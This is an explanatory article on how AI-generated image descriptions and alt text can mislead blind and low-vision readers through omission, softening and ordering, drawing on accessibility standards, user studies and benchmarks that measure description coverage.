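# Selective emphasis and omission in AI image descriptions and alt text

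## How a description can be accurate and still mislead

An image description is text that conveys an image to someone who does not see it. For most of the web's history, people wrote these descriptions, and many images had none. Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text and answer in text, can now also write them within seconds of a request. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people depend on these descriptions most and often cannot check them against the image. A description can mislead them even if every statement in it is true, by putting an important fact last, understating it, or leaving it out.

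### From image to speech

Alt text is a description attached to an image in a web page or post. Sighted visitors rarely see it because it sits in the page's code. Screen readers, which read a screen's content aloud or send it to a braille display, present the alt text in place of the image. A page's author can leave the alt text empty so that screen readers skip the image. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, recommends this only for decorative images in its *Images Tutorial*.

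Many images have no alt text, and physical objects, such as those in a kitchen cupboard, never do. AI description services can describe both. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. According to Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, the user takes a picture or shares one already on the phone, gets a description, and can then ask for more or call a volunteer. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photos and identifies products. According to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android*, it first gives a brief summary of a photo, and gives a far more detailed description only if the user taps "more info". Envision's app also describes scenes and answers questions about them.

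General-purpose assistants also describe images. Google built Gemini into TalkBack, the Android screen reader, to describe images that lack alt text, and *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* (Ghosh, 2025) announced that users could also ask it questions about an image or a whole screen. Other services describe live video. *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) introduced Guided vision, a mode in which Gemini talks the user through whatever the phone's camera is facing. A footnote warns against using it for navigation or obstacle detection. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reported on a 16-year-old who went on safari with an app called ScribeMe running in her smart glasses. The app continuously described the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing.

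According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the app sends the photo to OpenAI, whose model writes a reply word by word. The app waits for the full reply before presenting it, which suits screen readers better than words arriving one at a time. The phone's screen reader then reads the reply aloud, or the app's own voice does if no screen reader is running.

An app can send the model a written instruction along with the photo, and that instruction strongly influences what the listener hears. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an app modelled on Seeing AI and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to write one sentence that left out anything obvious to a blind person and included only what was very likely to be useful. The model received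 only this instruction and the photo, with no information about why the person had taken it.

Be My AI's replies are longer, but the sequence is similar. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed 11 blind people using it and found a fixed pattern of a photo, a lengthy description and then follow-up questions. The replies were more than ten times as long as the users' input. In both designs, the system makes its first selection of facts before the user has asked anything.

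### Who listens

Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Quagmire*, surveyed 1,735 adults in the United States for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025, including 1,070 with a disability or health condition and 368 who were blind or had low vision. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, then analysed the answers about visual description. There were 622 users of AI tools that turn pictures into text, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision. The figure of 705 users is slightly too high because it counts everyone who answered "yes" or "I am not sure" when asked whether they had used AI for this purpose, including 10 who skipped the later questions and 73 who turned out not to use such tools.

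Those 290 make up 79% of the survey's BLV participants. That percentage does not generalize to all blind people, because the survey included only people who already used AI, and 72% of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey is more informative about what AI users do. Among BLV users, 93% had AI read text to them, 78% used it for photos, 78% for scenes, and 76% for details of objects, such as what is in a can. About half (51%) used it every day, compared with 9% of sighted users.

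Disabled users, including BLV users, were also more likely than nondisabled users to call the descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% compared with 52%). This is a little odd, since the people least able to check the descriptions rated them higher. They may use better tools, have more practice taking the pictures, or miss errors that a sighted user would catch. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

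### What the standard requires

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, W3C's standard for websites, require images to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". This requirement, Success Criterion 1.1.1, is part of Level A, the most basic of three conformance levels. It has listed exceptions, such as decorative images and tests that would be invalid as text.

The description an image needs depends on the page it appears on. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* gives the example of a photograph of two leaders shaking hands. In a news story about a summit, it is enough to name them and say that they are shaking hands. On a site about the finer points of diplomacy, the same photograph needs the date and a further description of the room, the leaders' expressions and the other people present. A picture of the globe that links to a travel site's international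 section needs the alt text "International Travel", while a university using the same picture might need "International Campuses".

A description can breach the standard by leaving something out, even when every word is true. W3C's list of common failures includes text alternatives that omit information the image conveys through colour, and long descriptions that do not present the same information as the image. The criterion covers what websites publish, so it does not apply when a phone describes a shelf to the phone's owner. Its test is still sensible there, but it is harder to apply because there is no surrounding page from which to infer what the owner wants to know.

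### The rental photograph

In an invented example, a landlord advertises a flat with a photo of the living room. The photo shows a sofa, a large window, a plant, a wooden floor, a damp patch on the ceiling, and a bucket under the patch. A blind person looking for a flat hears Description A: "A sofa, a large window, a plant and a wooden floor."

A description can be scored on precision and coverage. Precision is the share of its statements that are true of the image. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of a list of facts about the image that it states correctly.

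precision = true statements ÷ all statements made

coverage = listed facts stated correctly ÷ all listed facts

Description A makes four statements, all true, so its precision is 100%. It states four of the six facts, so its coverage is 67%. The other two facts are omissions, meaning they are visible in the image but not stated in the description. They are also the two that would stop most people from signing a lease. Three other descriptions of the same photo provide a comparison.

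| Description | Text | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A sofa, a large window, a plant and a wooden floor. | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |
| B | A damp patch on the ceiling with a bucket under it. | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 |
| C | A sofa, a large window, a plant, a wooden floor, a bucket and slight discolouration on the ceiling. | 6 of 6 | 4 to 6 of 6 |
| D | A sofa, a large window, a plant, a wooden floor and a fireplace. | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |

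Description B has half the coverage of A but would be far more useful to a tenant. Description A scores higher because coverage, in this simple form, counts the plant and the damp patch equally. Giving enough extra weight to the damp patch would reverse the order. The simple count ignores salience, which is how much a fact matters to this reader, for this purpose, in this place. Description A would be adequate for someone who wanted to buy the sofa.

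Description C is harder to mark, because a lenient marker would credit it with all six facts and a strict one with only four. "Slight discolouration" is true of a damp patch, but it is also true of old paint, and it makes the fault sound cosmetic. This is softening, which means stating a fact in words that make it sound milder or less certain than the image shows. C also mentions the bucket among the furniture instead of connecting it to the ceiling, so it sounds like something left over from cleaning.

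C also has a problem of emphasis, the weight a description gives a fact through order, length and wording. W3C's *Tips and Tricks* advises authors to put the most important information at the beginning of alt text. This matters more in speech than in print, where readers can easily skip ahead. A listener working through thirty listings will cut many descriptions off after a few words, and may not hear about the damp because C mentions it last.

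### Why silence misleads

Description A does not state the condition of the ceiling, but the tenant will still reasonably conclude that the room is sound. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this kind of inference in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people in conversation expect one another to be cooperative, which includes giving as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, though the teacher never says so.

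The tenant assumes, roughly, that the describer wants to help them judge the room, can see the ceiling, and would mention a leak because it matters to the tenant and takes only a few words to report. Since the description mentions no leak, the tenant concludes that there is none.

Every step of this reasoning is sound if the describer is a friend standing in the room, but any of them may fail with a model. The model may not have been told that the listener is looking for a flat, or it may not have detected the damp patch. Under a one-sentence limit, like the one Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues set, mentioning the damp also means leaving out something else, such as the sofa or the window.

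How much silence is worth depends on how often the describer would stay silent about damp that was there. Call that rate *m*, let *p* be the share of listing photos that show damp, and assume that nobody ever reports damp that is not there. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of damp after a description that does not mention it:

P(damp | no mention) = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose, using made-up rates, that one photo in ten shows damp. If a friend fails to mention damp in one of every twenty photos that show it, a description from them that doesn't mention damp lowers the chance that it's there from 10% to about 0.6%. If a model leaves it out six times in ten, the same omission lowers the chance only to about 6%. A tenant who trusts the model's omission as much as the friend's would underestimate the risk about elevenfold.

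A polished style can make this worse. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that people may trust a model's answer because it is long, detailed and human-like. Two more sentences about the sofa's fabric and the light from the window would make Description A seem more thorough and its omission of the ceiling more reassuring, but the tenant still wouldn't learn about the leak.

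### Omission and hallucination

Description D has a different problem: the fireplace is a hallucination, a statement for which the image gives no evidence, and it lowers precision to 80%. Research on AI descriptions often counts hallucinations, and readers can easily mistake the resulting figures for a judgment of the whole description. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues scored each first description 3 if it contained no hallucination, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. Nearly 92% scored 3. Description A would also have scored 3, so the result is encouraging about precision but does not measure omission.

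Participants in the diary study asked follow-up questions in 375 of 551 entries, typically about less prominent details or to have text read out word for word. One said that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". The researchers had kept the first descriptions short partly to prompt such questions, so the count overstates how often an ordinary description leaves out something people want to know. They rated the answers on a finer scale, where "partially correct" meant that an answer omitted something but contained nothing false.

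The two failures also differ in how likely the user is to notice them. One of Hanuschock and Silverman's respondents asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to take four chewable tablets twice a day. (Be My Eyes tells users not to rely on Be My AI for medicines.) The respondent caught this absurd answer. Many hallucinations are less obvious, but each one still makes a claim that the user can doubt or ask someone about. Description A gives the tenant no such claim to question.

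The survey's figures on harm may miss some of the harm caused by omissions. Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. But people can report only the mistakes they discover. They may never discover an omission, or its effects may appear months later, for example as a wet carpet that nobody connects with the description.

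A description can mislead without anyone intending to deceive. A landlord who wrote Description A to hide the leak would be acting dishonestly, but a model could produce the same sentence because it was told to be brief and the furniture takes up most of the frame. The tenant ends up with the same false belief either way, though the difference matters for deciding whom to blame and what to correct. Someone checking the description can therefore ignore motive and ask what a reader with the tenant's purpose would conclude from it, and whether the photo supports that conclusion.

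## Deciding what to put first for the reader and the page

Anyone describing the rental photograph needs to know that the reader is looking for a home to see that the damp patch should come first. So the first task is to decide what the description must state, what it can add if there is room, and what it should leave out. People who write alt text often do this in their heads. A model that describes a crowded room in one sentence also chooses what to include, but it is hard to call that choice wrong unless someone has first worked out what the reader needed.

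### What readers want on different sites

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States about images from seven kinds of sources. Participants opened three to five sites or apps on their own phones, looked for images, and discussed what they would want a description to include.

| Where the image appears | What participants wanted to know |
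|---|---|
| News sites | Why the editors chose this picture, who is in it, what they are doing, the setting |
| Social networks | Who is there, their expressions, what they are doing, any striking clothes |
| Shopping sites | Colour, material, cut, how clothes fit the model, logos, damage |
| Employers' sites | Whether staff look happy, how they dress, how diverse they are, what the workplace is like |
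| Dating sites | Hair, build, expression, tattoos, the setting of the photo |
| Documents and slides | Whether the image is decorative and, if not, the content it is there to convey |
| E-publications | Much the same as for documents, often with diagrams, charts or maps in mind |

For all seven sources, participants wanted to know whether people were present, what the objects were, and the wording of any text in the image. Other details mattered for only one source, such as tattoos on dating sites and damage on shopping sites. One participant, thinking of eBay, wanted to hear about "any scratches or dents or cracks", which are the same sort of detail as the damp ceiling.

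These results show the range of what people want, but not how common each wish is, because the researchers listed an item if even one participant thought it important. Some of the wishes are also hypothetical, since none of the 28 participants had visited a dating site. Participants disagreed about length too. One no longer had time for full detail and didn't need to know "that a bird was flying over the people", while another preferred "sensory overload" to missing something.

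In the interviews, people discussed different pictures on different sites, so some of the variation could come from the pictures rather than the sites. Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) also interviewed 28 people for *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, but kept the pictures the same. They used five images and five scenarios, each combining a place where someone encounters an image with a reason for looking at it. The scenarios were reading about working conditions on a news site, buying a gift, finding out what a friend had been doing, planning a trip, and sharing a photo of one's own.

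That design produced 700 answers, and Stangl and colleagues found that participants asked for quite different details about the same image depending on the scenario. News readers asked what people were doing and what the work setting was like, while shoppers asked about the things they could buy. On social media, participants wanted to know why the friend had posted the picture. They wanted some details in every scenario, including who the people were, their gender and style of dress, where the scene was and what was happening. Height, posture, profession and race mattered only in some scenarios.

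Stangl and colleagues suggest that the constant items could form a "minimum viable description" for when nobody knows the reader's purpose. This is a sensible fallback, but it would not help the tenant, because ceiling damage is not on the list. The list is also unordered, so it doesn't help a describer choose the opening words.

According to Stangl, quoted in CU Boulder's (2021) account of the study, the researchers first told participants as much as possible about each image, so participants could ask for details they already knew were there. A tenant who doesn't know that the ceiling is damp, for example, can't ask about it. The study is therefore a poor imitation of ordinary browsing but a good model for a describer, who should ask what the reader would want to hear if they knew everything in the picture.

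Some participants asked for details a picture can't show, such as how the food tasted or what the photographer had intended. A person who was there might know, but a model working only from the image would have to guess and could easily hallucinate.

### Replacing an image and supplementing it

The text around an image is the obvious place to look for its purpose, and the nearest text is often a caption. Using the caption as the alt text is tempting, especially since captions are much more common than alt text. Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Concadia*, from 10,000 Wikipedia articles, that about 91% of images had a caption and only 6% had alt text, some of which was just "alt text" or "Image".

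Kreiss and colleagues argue that a description replaces an image for someone who cannot see it, while a caption supplements an image that the reader can already see. Their opening example is a photo from Wikipedia's article on bananas. The alt text describes the visible scene, while the caption gives almost no visual detail and explains why the photo matters to the article. Much AI research calls both "captions", which hides the difference.

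To study the difference between descriptions and captions, researchers collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both. The descriptions contained more adjectives and ordinary nouns, with phrases such as "white shirt" and "dark hair" among the most frequent, while the captions contained more proper names. The researchers also showed people images with either the description or the caption, and analysed answers from 277 participants. Participants found the descriptions more useful for imagining the picture, and learned more from the captions that they couldn't have learned from the picture itself. Because participants could see the images as they answered, the results support the distinction but don't show which details a blind reader would need.

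Suppose the landlord in the rental listing captions the photo "Bright, newly decorated living room". A sighted visitor reads the caption, sees the ceiling in the photo and discounts the claim. If the alt text repeats the caption instead of describing the photo, a blind visitor gets the landlord's claim without the evidence against it.

Captions are still useful to a describer. Kreiss and colleagues trained models to write descriptions and scored the results with CIDEr, a reference-based metric that measures how closely a text resembles one written by a person. Their best model scored 0.21 from the image alone and 0.32 when it also received the following paragraph of the article. A paragraph from another image's page gave only 0.22, so the gain came from relevant text. With the caption as input, the score rose to 1.18. Much of that increase may come from names and wording that the captions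 share with the alt text, and a description that resembles Wikipedia's alt text isn't necessarily useful. But descriptions often lack names. A description of politicians in a news photo should identify them, and a describer who doesn't recognize their faces can't get their names from the image alone.

### How a context-aware system works

*Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) presents a Chrome extension that uses the web page to decide what to describe in an image. The user clicks an image, waits 30 seconds to a minute, and gets a short description with the option of a longer one.

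Mohanbabu and Pavel first gave the image and the page's code to GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model. The model tended to repeat the page's content, such as by summarizing the article when given a news photo, so they divided the work into stages.

The extension begins by collecting the page's title, web address and text, as well as any alt text the image already has. It gives each piece of page text a score for how likely it is to concern the image:

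relevance = 0.55 × proximity + 0.10 × layout + 0.35 × similarity

Proximity measures how near the text is to the image. The layout score is 0.9 for text beside the image and 0.8 for text above or below it, a small difference that mostly breaks ties. Similarity comes from CLIP, a model that rates how well text matches a picture. If the similarity is almost zero, as it often is for menus and advertisements, the system discards the text.

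The system also has to establish the image's role. GPT-4 infers the site's type and purpose from the web address, and GPT-4V drafts a description to suit that purpose. GPT-4V then picks out words in the draft and page text that refer to something visible, and matches each to part of the image. For example, it might match "Rose Garden" in the text to the flowers in the background. It merges duplicates and drops words it cannot match.

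GPT-4V then writes the full description from the image and the remaining words. Because the model would not identify people, the system replaces names with placeholders such as "person A" and restores them afterwards. The system produces three versions, asks the model to choose the one that is most objective and has the most visual details and names, and then shortens it.

This design checks claims against the image before the final writing, so the only later check on a claim added during the writing is the choice among three versions. That choice favours versions with more detail, so one that gives nine facts about the sofa and omits the damp could beat one that gives five facts including the damp.

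GPT-4V is now several generations old. A current model would probably need less help to distinguish the page's content from the picture's, and an assistant that can process a whole screen, such as Gemini in TalkBack, already receives some of the page. The decisions remain the same, even if a single request now covers all of them.

Mohanbabu and Pavel tested the system on 24 images, each from a different shopping, news, social media or blog site. They compared its output with descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from the image alone and from the image plus the page's code. Two researchers judged 708 sentences for accuracy, objectivity and relevance without knowing which system had written them. The three systems scored about equally, so the page text had not caused extra hallucinations. Like precision, though, all three measures do not capture omissions.

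They then asked 12 blind people, all regular users of AI description tools, to compare the context-aware descriptions with ones written from the image alone. For six images chosen by the researchers, participants weren't told which description was which, and they preferred the context-aware one 76% of the time. On average, they rated it higher for quality (4.1 out of 5, against 3.5) and for how easily they could imagine the picture (4.1 against 3.3). Each participant also picked two images from sites of their own choice. These descriptions were labelled, and participants preferred the context-aware one for 16 of the 24 images and the image-only one for five.

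The participants' comments explain the preference better than the averages. On a page selling a sofa, the image-only description covered the room, including the rug and the light from the window, while the context-aware one described the upholstery and the wood. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the context-aware description. The other two wanted the room described as well, and one said this helped him judge how the sofa would go with other furniture. For a news photo of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the context-aware description gave their names but left out that they were walking side by side with serious expressions. Some participants missed having these details.

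The plausibility ratings deserve more caution. Participants found the context-aware descriptions more believable, and one said he trusted them more because they contained details that were also on the page. His reaction is natural, but the system had taken those details from the page, so the match adds no evidence that the descriptions are accurate. Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that errors that match the page may be harder for readers to doubt.

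### An inventory or a selection

Some people would avoid choosing what to put first by describing everything in the picture evenly and letting the reader decide what matters. This is appealing because the describer often cannot know whether the reader is interested in the flat or the sofa. Some of the people Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed regarded access to everything a sighted person can see as a matter of equity. Others did not want the describer's opinions, and one said he didn't want a third party telling him that somebody was handsome.

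However, a list that gives every item equal emphasis can also mislead. The 2020 study took its title from a participant's complaint about an automatic Facebook description that read "person, shoes, and trees". The participant wondered whether the person was naked apart from the shoes, or standing on top of a tree. The list was presumably accurate, but it failed because it left out how the things related to one another, just as Description C separates the bucket from the leak.

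Even an inventory of an image is incomplete, so someone has to decide what goes first and where to stop. Those decisions depend on a purpose, whether or not anyone states it. *How to write an image description*, a practitioner's guide, gives two descriptions of one photo, and it would be odd to call either one neutral. On the artist's own website, the text covers the dog's colouring, the autumn leaves and the sunlight. In a flashcard app with hundreds of pictures, "dog in field" or even "dog" may be enough.

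Descriptions written without the page's context can still be slanted, because models add their own interpretations. Mohanbabu and Pavel found image-only descriptions that called a pattern "harmonious" or praised a scene's opulence. They noticed fewer such remarks in the context-aware descriptions, but some of these came straight from the page. One photo, from a Twitter post about Billie Eilish's change of brand, showed the singer holding her awards. The context-aware description said the awards' golden shine stood for "both a brand transformation and her rise as a global phenomenon". The image-only description said she was "conveying a sense of accomplishment and pride", which is also an interpretation, but a blander one that did not come from the post.

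Much of the dispute comes from treating the page's purpose and the reader's purpose as the same thing. They are often close, as when a newspaper's editors and readers both care about who shook hands with whom. They differ on a rental listing, which is there to let the flat, while the reader wants to find out what is wrong with it. Mohanbabu and Pavel's prompt asked for details that would "reinforce the purpose of the webpage". That works well for a food blog, and a participant who tried one was pleased to hear about the food before the background, but for a rental listing it amounts to asking the model to help the landlord let the flat.

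The relevance formula could bias the result in the same way. Suppose "Bright, newly decorated living room" appears beside the photo, and a note about pending ceiling repairs appears at the bottom of the page. With invented proximity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and a similarity of 0.3 for both, the sales line scores 0.69 and the repair note 0.24. By choosing the layout, the landlord partly controls what the model attends to.

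Checking words against the image should remove "newly decorated" if the model sees no sign of new decoration, but it cannot restore a visible fault that the page never mentions unless the model's own draft happened to include it.

A selective description is still the better choice when the reader's purpose is reasonably clear, because many listeners stop listening early. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) also found that blind and low-vision readers consider relevance to the context when they rate descriptions. But the describer should use the page only to work out what the reader is trying to decide, and take the content of the description from the image. An inventory of what the image shows is useful as a second layer. Mohanbabu and Pavel's extension offers both versions, partly so that readers can compare them and spot errors.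 Several participants asked for a combination of the two.

### Race, gender and disability

Deciding what to put first is harder when describing people, because the facts that readers want may not be visible. A photo shows skin, hair, clothes and perhaps a cane, but not how a person identifies.

Participants in the 2020 study disagreed about whether descriptions should mention race. Some wanted it when the story concerned social justice or culture. Others always wanted it, because a sighted reader would get that information. Still others doubted that anyone could judge race accurately from a picture. One participant wanted to know from photos of a company's board whether its members were "a bunch of white guys", which an accurate description such as "eight people around a table" would not tell him.

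Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users for *It's Complicated*. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were transgender, non-binary or otherwise not cisgender, and three were in both groups. Bennett, who is blind, recruited them mainly through activist groups, so they were probably more used to discussing identity than most people. The participants wanted more information about appearance than descriptions usually give, but they were wary of putting it in every description and thought the right wording depended on what the describer knew about the person.

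The ways they described themselves show why it is hard to choose one label. Some used "person of color" in mostly white or professional company and "Black" or "brown" among friends. One woman told blind listeners that she had "caramel, Brown skin" because she thought many of them did not realize how many shades brown covers. Another participant was proud of being blind and autistic but not of their chronic illnesses, and spoke of them differently. Some transgender and non-binary participants did not disclose their gender in certain settings. A model that assigns a gender from a photo could therefore get it wrong, or could correctly reveal what the person had chosen not to disclose.

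Gender is especially awkward to describe because a photograph cannot establish it, yet many readers will be frustrated if a describer never mentions it. It was among the details that participants in the 2021 scenario study wanted every time. The risk of error also varies between groups. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research in which face-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women more often than lighter-skinned men.

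A reasonable rule is to use an identity term when the person has used it publicly, for example in a biography or their own post, and when it matters to the reader. Otherwise the description can give relevant visible features, such as dark brown skin or a long beard. But many readers will then guess race from skin tone themselves, and some may not know what the visual terms imply. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants struggled to choose skin tones and hairstyles for cartoon versions of themselves, and one searched the web for the terms. For the board photo, "eight men, all of whom appear to be white" may be more useful than a description of eight complexions, as long as "appear" marks it as a judgment.

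A describer should apply the same rule to everyone in the picture. Listeners assume that a description mentions whatever is notable, so if it gives race only for the one Black member of a group, they will conclude that the others are white and that the describer regards being white as ordinary.

A describer cannot ask fictional people how they identify. Edwards, Polster and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *That's in the eye of the beholder*, using drawings of disabled characters that Google had commissioned. For such drawings, the artist or publisher can at least state what they intended, and the describer can use that.

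### Writing the specification

Deciding on content before wording seems to help people who write alt text. Mack, Cutrell and colleagues (*Designing Tools for High-Quality Alt Text Authoring*, 2021) tested several writing interfaces and found that those that helped writers choose what to include led to better alt text. They also found that writers and screen reader users differed considerably on what "high-quality" meant, which is a good reason to have a blind reader review the specification as well as the finished text. The following procedure applies these findings, though none of the studies tested this exact sequence.

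1. Read just enough of the page to name the reader and the decision they face. If the purpose is unclear, write down the likeliest ones.
2. List what is visible before reading the rest of the page. Include people, the main objects, any text, and how these relate to one another.
3. Mark each fact that could change the reader's decision as "must state". Look especially for facts that the page's owner would prefer to leave out. Anyone who later scores the description can give these facts numerical weights.
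4. Return to the page for names and exact terms. Leave out praise and any claim that the image does not support, or attribute it to the page.
5. For people, record where each identity term comes from, and apply the same rule to everyone shown.
6. Write the "must state" facts first, in plain words. Then check every statement against the image, and check every "must state" fact against the text.

A model can follow the same steps. Asking it to list the visible facts in a separate request, before it receives any page text, should keep the sales copy from influencing the list.

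For the rental photograph, the reader is a possible tenant deciding whether to visit or rent the flat. The damp patch and the bucket are "must state" facts, and the description has to connect them. The window and floor come next because they belong to the flat, and the sofa and plant can go last. The description leaves out "bright, newly decorated". It might read: "A living room with a damp patch on the ceiling and a bucket under it. It has a large window, a wooden floor, a sofa and a plant." This covers all six facts in 28 words. A listener who stops after the first sentence still hears about the leak.

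## Measuring how much of an image a description covers

A list of six facts was enough to score the descriptions of the rental photograph. To compare models, researchers need a similar list for each of several hundred images and a reliable way to tell whether a long description states each fact. They check the description against annotated facts, have a language model answer questions about the image from the description alone, or ask which of two descriptions of the same image is better.

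Older reference-based metrics such as CIDEr do not measure coverage well, because a long description can be accurately worded in many different ways. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, tested such metrics by adding false details to accurate descriptions. The accurate descriptions scored 6.4 on CIDEr, while the versions with false relations between objects scored 6.7.

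### Checking against a list of facts

*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models via Directed Scene Graph for Comprehensive Image Captioning* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CompreCap, an early benchmark of this kind. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, the attributes of each object, and the relations between pairs of objects. In a directed graph, each link runs from one object to the other, so "bucket under damp patch" differs from "damp patch under bucket". Some earlier metrics matched objects, attributes and relations separately, so a description could swap the colours of two objects without lowering its score.

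Annotators outlined and labelled the objects in 560 photographs, then wrote down their attributes and main relations. Scoring a description takes four steps:

1. Software extracts the nouns and matches them by meaning to the annotated objects, which gives a score for objects.
2. A language model, Llama 3, reads the sentences about each matched object and rates from 0 to 5 how well they convey its attributes.
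3. Llama 3 does the same for relations.
4. A weighted average combines the three scores, each rescaled to 0–100.

CompreCap score = 0.25 × objects + 0.35 × attributes + 0.40 × relations

Lu and colleagues gave relations the most weight because they are the hardest to describe, but that doesn't mean they matter most to a reader. The attribute and relation scores cover only objects the description mentions, so Description A would lose marks for the missing damp patch and bucket only in the object score, which counts for a quarter of the total. A separate CompreCap score weights each object by its share of the picture's area, so a patch filling 2% of the photo would count for 2%.

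The results are now mostly of historical interest. Human writers covered 77.6% of the objects, and GPT-4o, the best model overall, covered 72.8%. MiniGPT4-v2, a small model, wrote the longest descriptions, at about 350 words each, and had the lowest overall score.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, use a plain checklist. For each of 300 images, an annotator writes a long description and a second annotator reviews it. Annotators then break it into yes-or-no items, about 50 per image. A language model reads only the description under test and marks each item correct, wrong or not mentioned. CAPEval's two scores differ from precision and coverage as defined earlier:

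CAPEval Coverage = (correct + wrong) ÷ all items

CAPEval Precision = correct ÷ (correct + wrong)

A fact that the description gets wrong still counts as covered. Precision considers only the items on the checklist, so the invented fireplace in Description D would not lower the score unless one of the items was about a fireplace. Multiplying Coverage by Precision gives roughly the share of facts stated correctly, which is coverage in the ordinary sense. The smallest and largest versions of InternVL3.5, an open-weight model, have almost the same CAPEval Coverage (48.3% and 48.6%), but they get about 31% and 38% of the items right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest Coverage, at 80.2%, and got about 66% right.

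A checklist can also give some facts extra weight by accident. Liu and colleagues publish one complete list, with 56 items for a photo of an amusement park. Nine of the items concern one person standing beside a pool, with three on whether the person is there, two on whether they are facing away, and four on what they are wearing. The purple roller coaster in the foreground gets four items. A description that leaves out the person therefore misses 16% of the items, more than twice as many as one that leaves out the roller coaster.

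The benchmark was meant to help developers choose descriptions for training other models. Across ten models that write descriptions, CAPEval Coverage predicted how well other models understood images after training on the descriptions, while Precision predicted how well image generators performed after training on them. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, but it does not show which matters more to a person listening to a description.

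### Answering questions from the description alone

If a description conveys an image well, someone who has only read the description should be able to answer questions about the image. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to IIW-400, a set of images with detailed human-written descriptions. To measure coverage, they have a model answer multiple-choice questions using only the description, and the score is the share it gets right. The questions range from where someone probably took the photo to what is on the left side of a table. To measure factuality, they have GPT-4o split the description into single claims and judge each one against the image and the human description. The score is the share of claims it judges true.

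Reporting both scores shows when a change improves one at the expense of the other. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to several newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano scored 78.9% for factuality and 62.6% for coverage. A correction system that removes claims it cannot verify raised factuality to 83.1% but lowered coverage to 57.2%. Showing the model three detailed human descriptions first had the opposite effect, lowering factuality to 77.1% and raising coverage to 67.1%.

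*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are everyday photos, documents, shopping pages and scenes a robot might work in. OpenAI models wrote the questions from a list of 69 kinds of information. To remove questions answerable by common sense, the researchers had a language model try each one ten times without seeing the image or any description, and dropped those it got right too often. Two vision-language models then checked the remaining questions, and people reviewed any that the models disagreed on or flagged.

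The answering model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads a description and chooses an option for each question. Except on yes-or-no questions, it can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/*K* + 0.05, where *K* is the number of ordinary options. With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 average for a random guess.

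Six invented questions about the rental photograph, each with four options, illustrate the scoring. Suppose the options for the ceiling question include "a damp patch" and "old paint", and the answering model chooses "old paint" because of the phrase "slight discolouration" in Description C.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people sit on? | correct | cannot answer | correct |
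| How large is the window? | correct | cannot answer | correct |
| What is the floor made of? | correct | cannot answer | correct |
| What is growing in the room? | correct | cannot answer | correct |
| What is wrong with the ceiling? | cannot answer | correct | wrong |
| What container is on the floor? | cannot answer | correct | correct |
| Share correct | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| CaptionQA score | 77% | 53% | 83% |

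Description A's score is (4 + 2 × 0.30) ÷ 6, or 77%, even though it omits the leak. Description C would have scored 88% if it had left out the ceiling, because "cannot answer" scores higher than a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues chose this rule to discourage misleading detail, which is reasonable for hallucinations. But a tenant who read "slight discolouration" could at least have asked about it.

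The ceiling question also tells the answering model that something is wrong with the ceiling, a hint the tenant never gets.

An empty description would also score well above zero on CaptionQA, at about 30% on four-option questions if the answering model always chose "cannot answer". Without a description, Qwen2.5-72B chose that option 92.6% of the time and guessed on the rest.

GPT-5 had the highest score, 90.3%. It answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images. Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points when the answers had to come from its own descriptions. The drop was smallest for shopping pages (5 points) and largest for the robot scenes (14 points).

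A model can also be good at answering questions about an image and still describe it poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open-weight model, were only 1.1 points apart when answering from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the answers came from their descriptions. The paper's abstract gives a difference of up to 32% for "nearly identical" models, but that figure comes from GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about nine points apart on the images.

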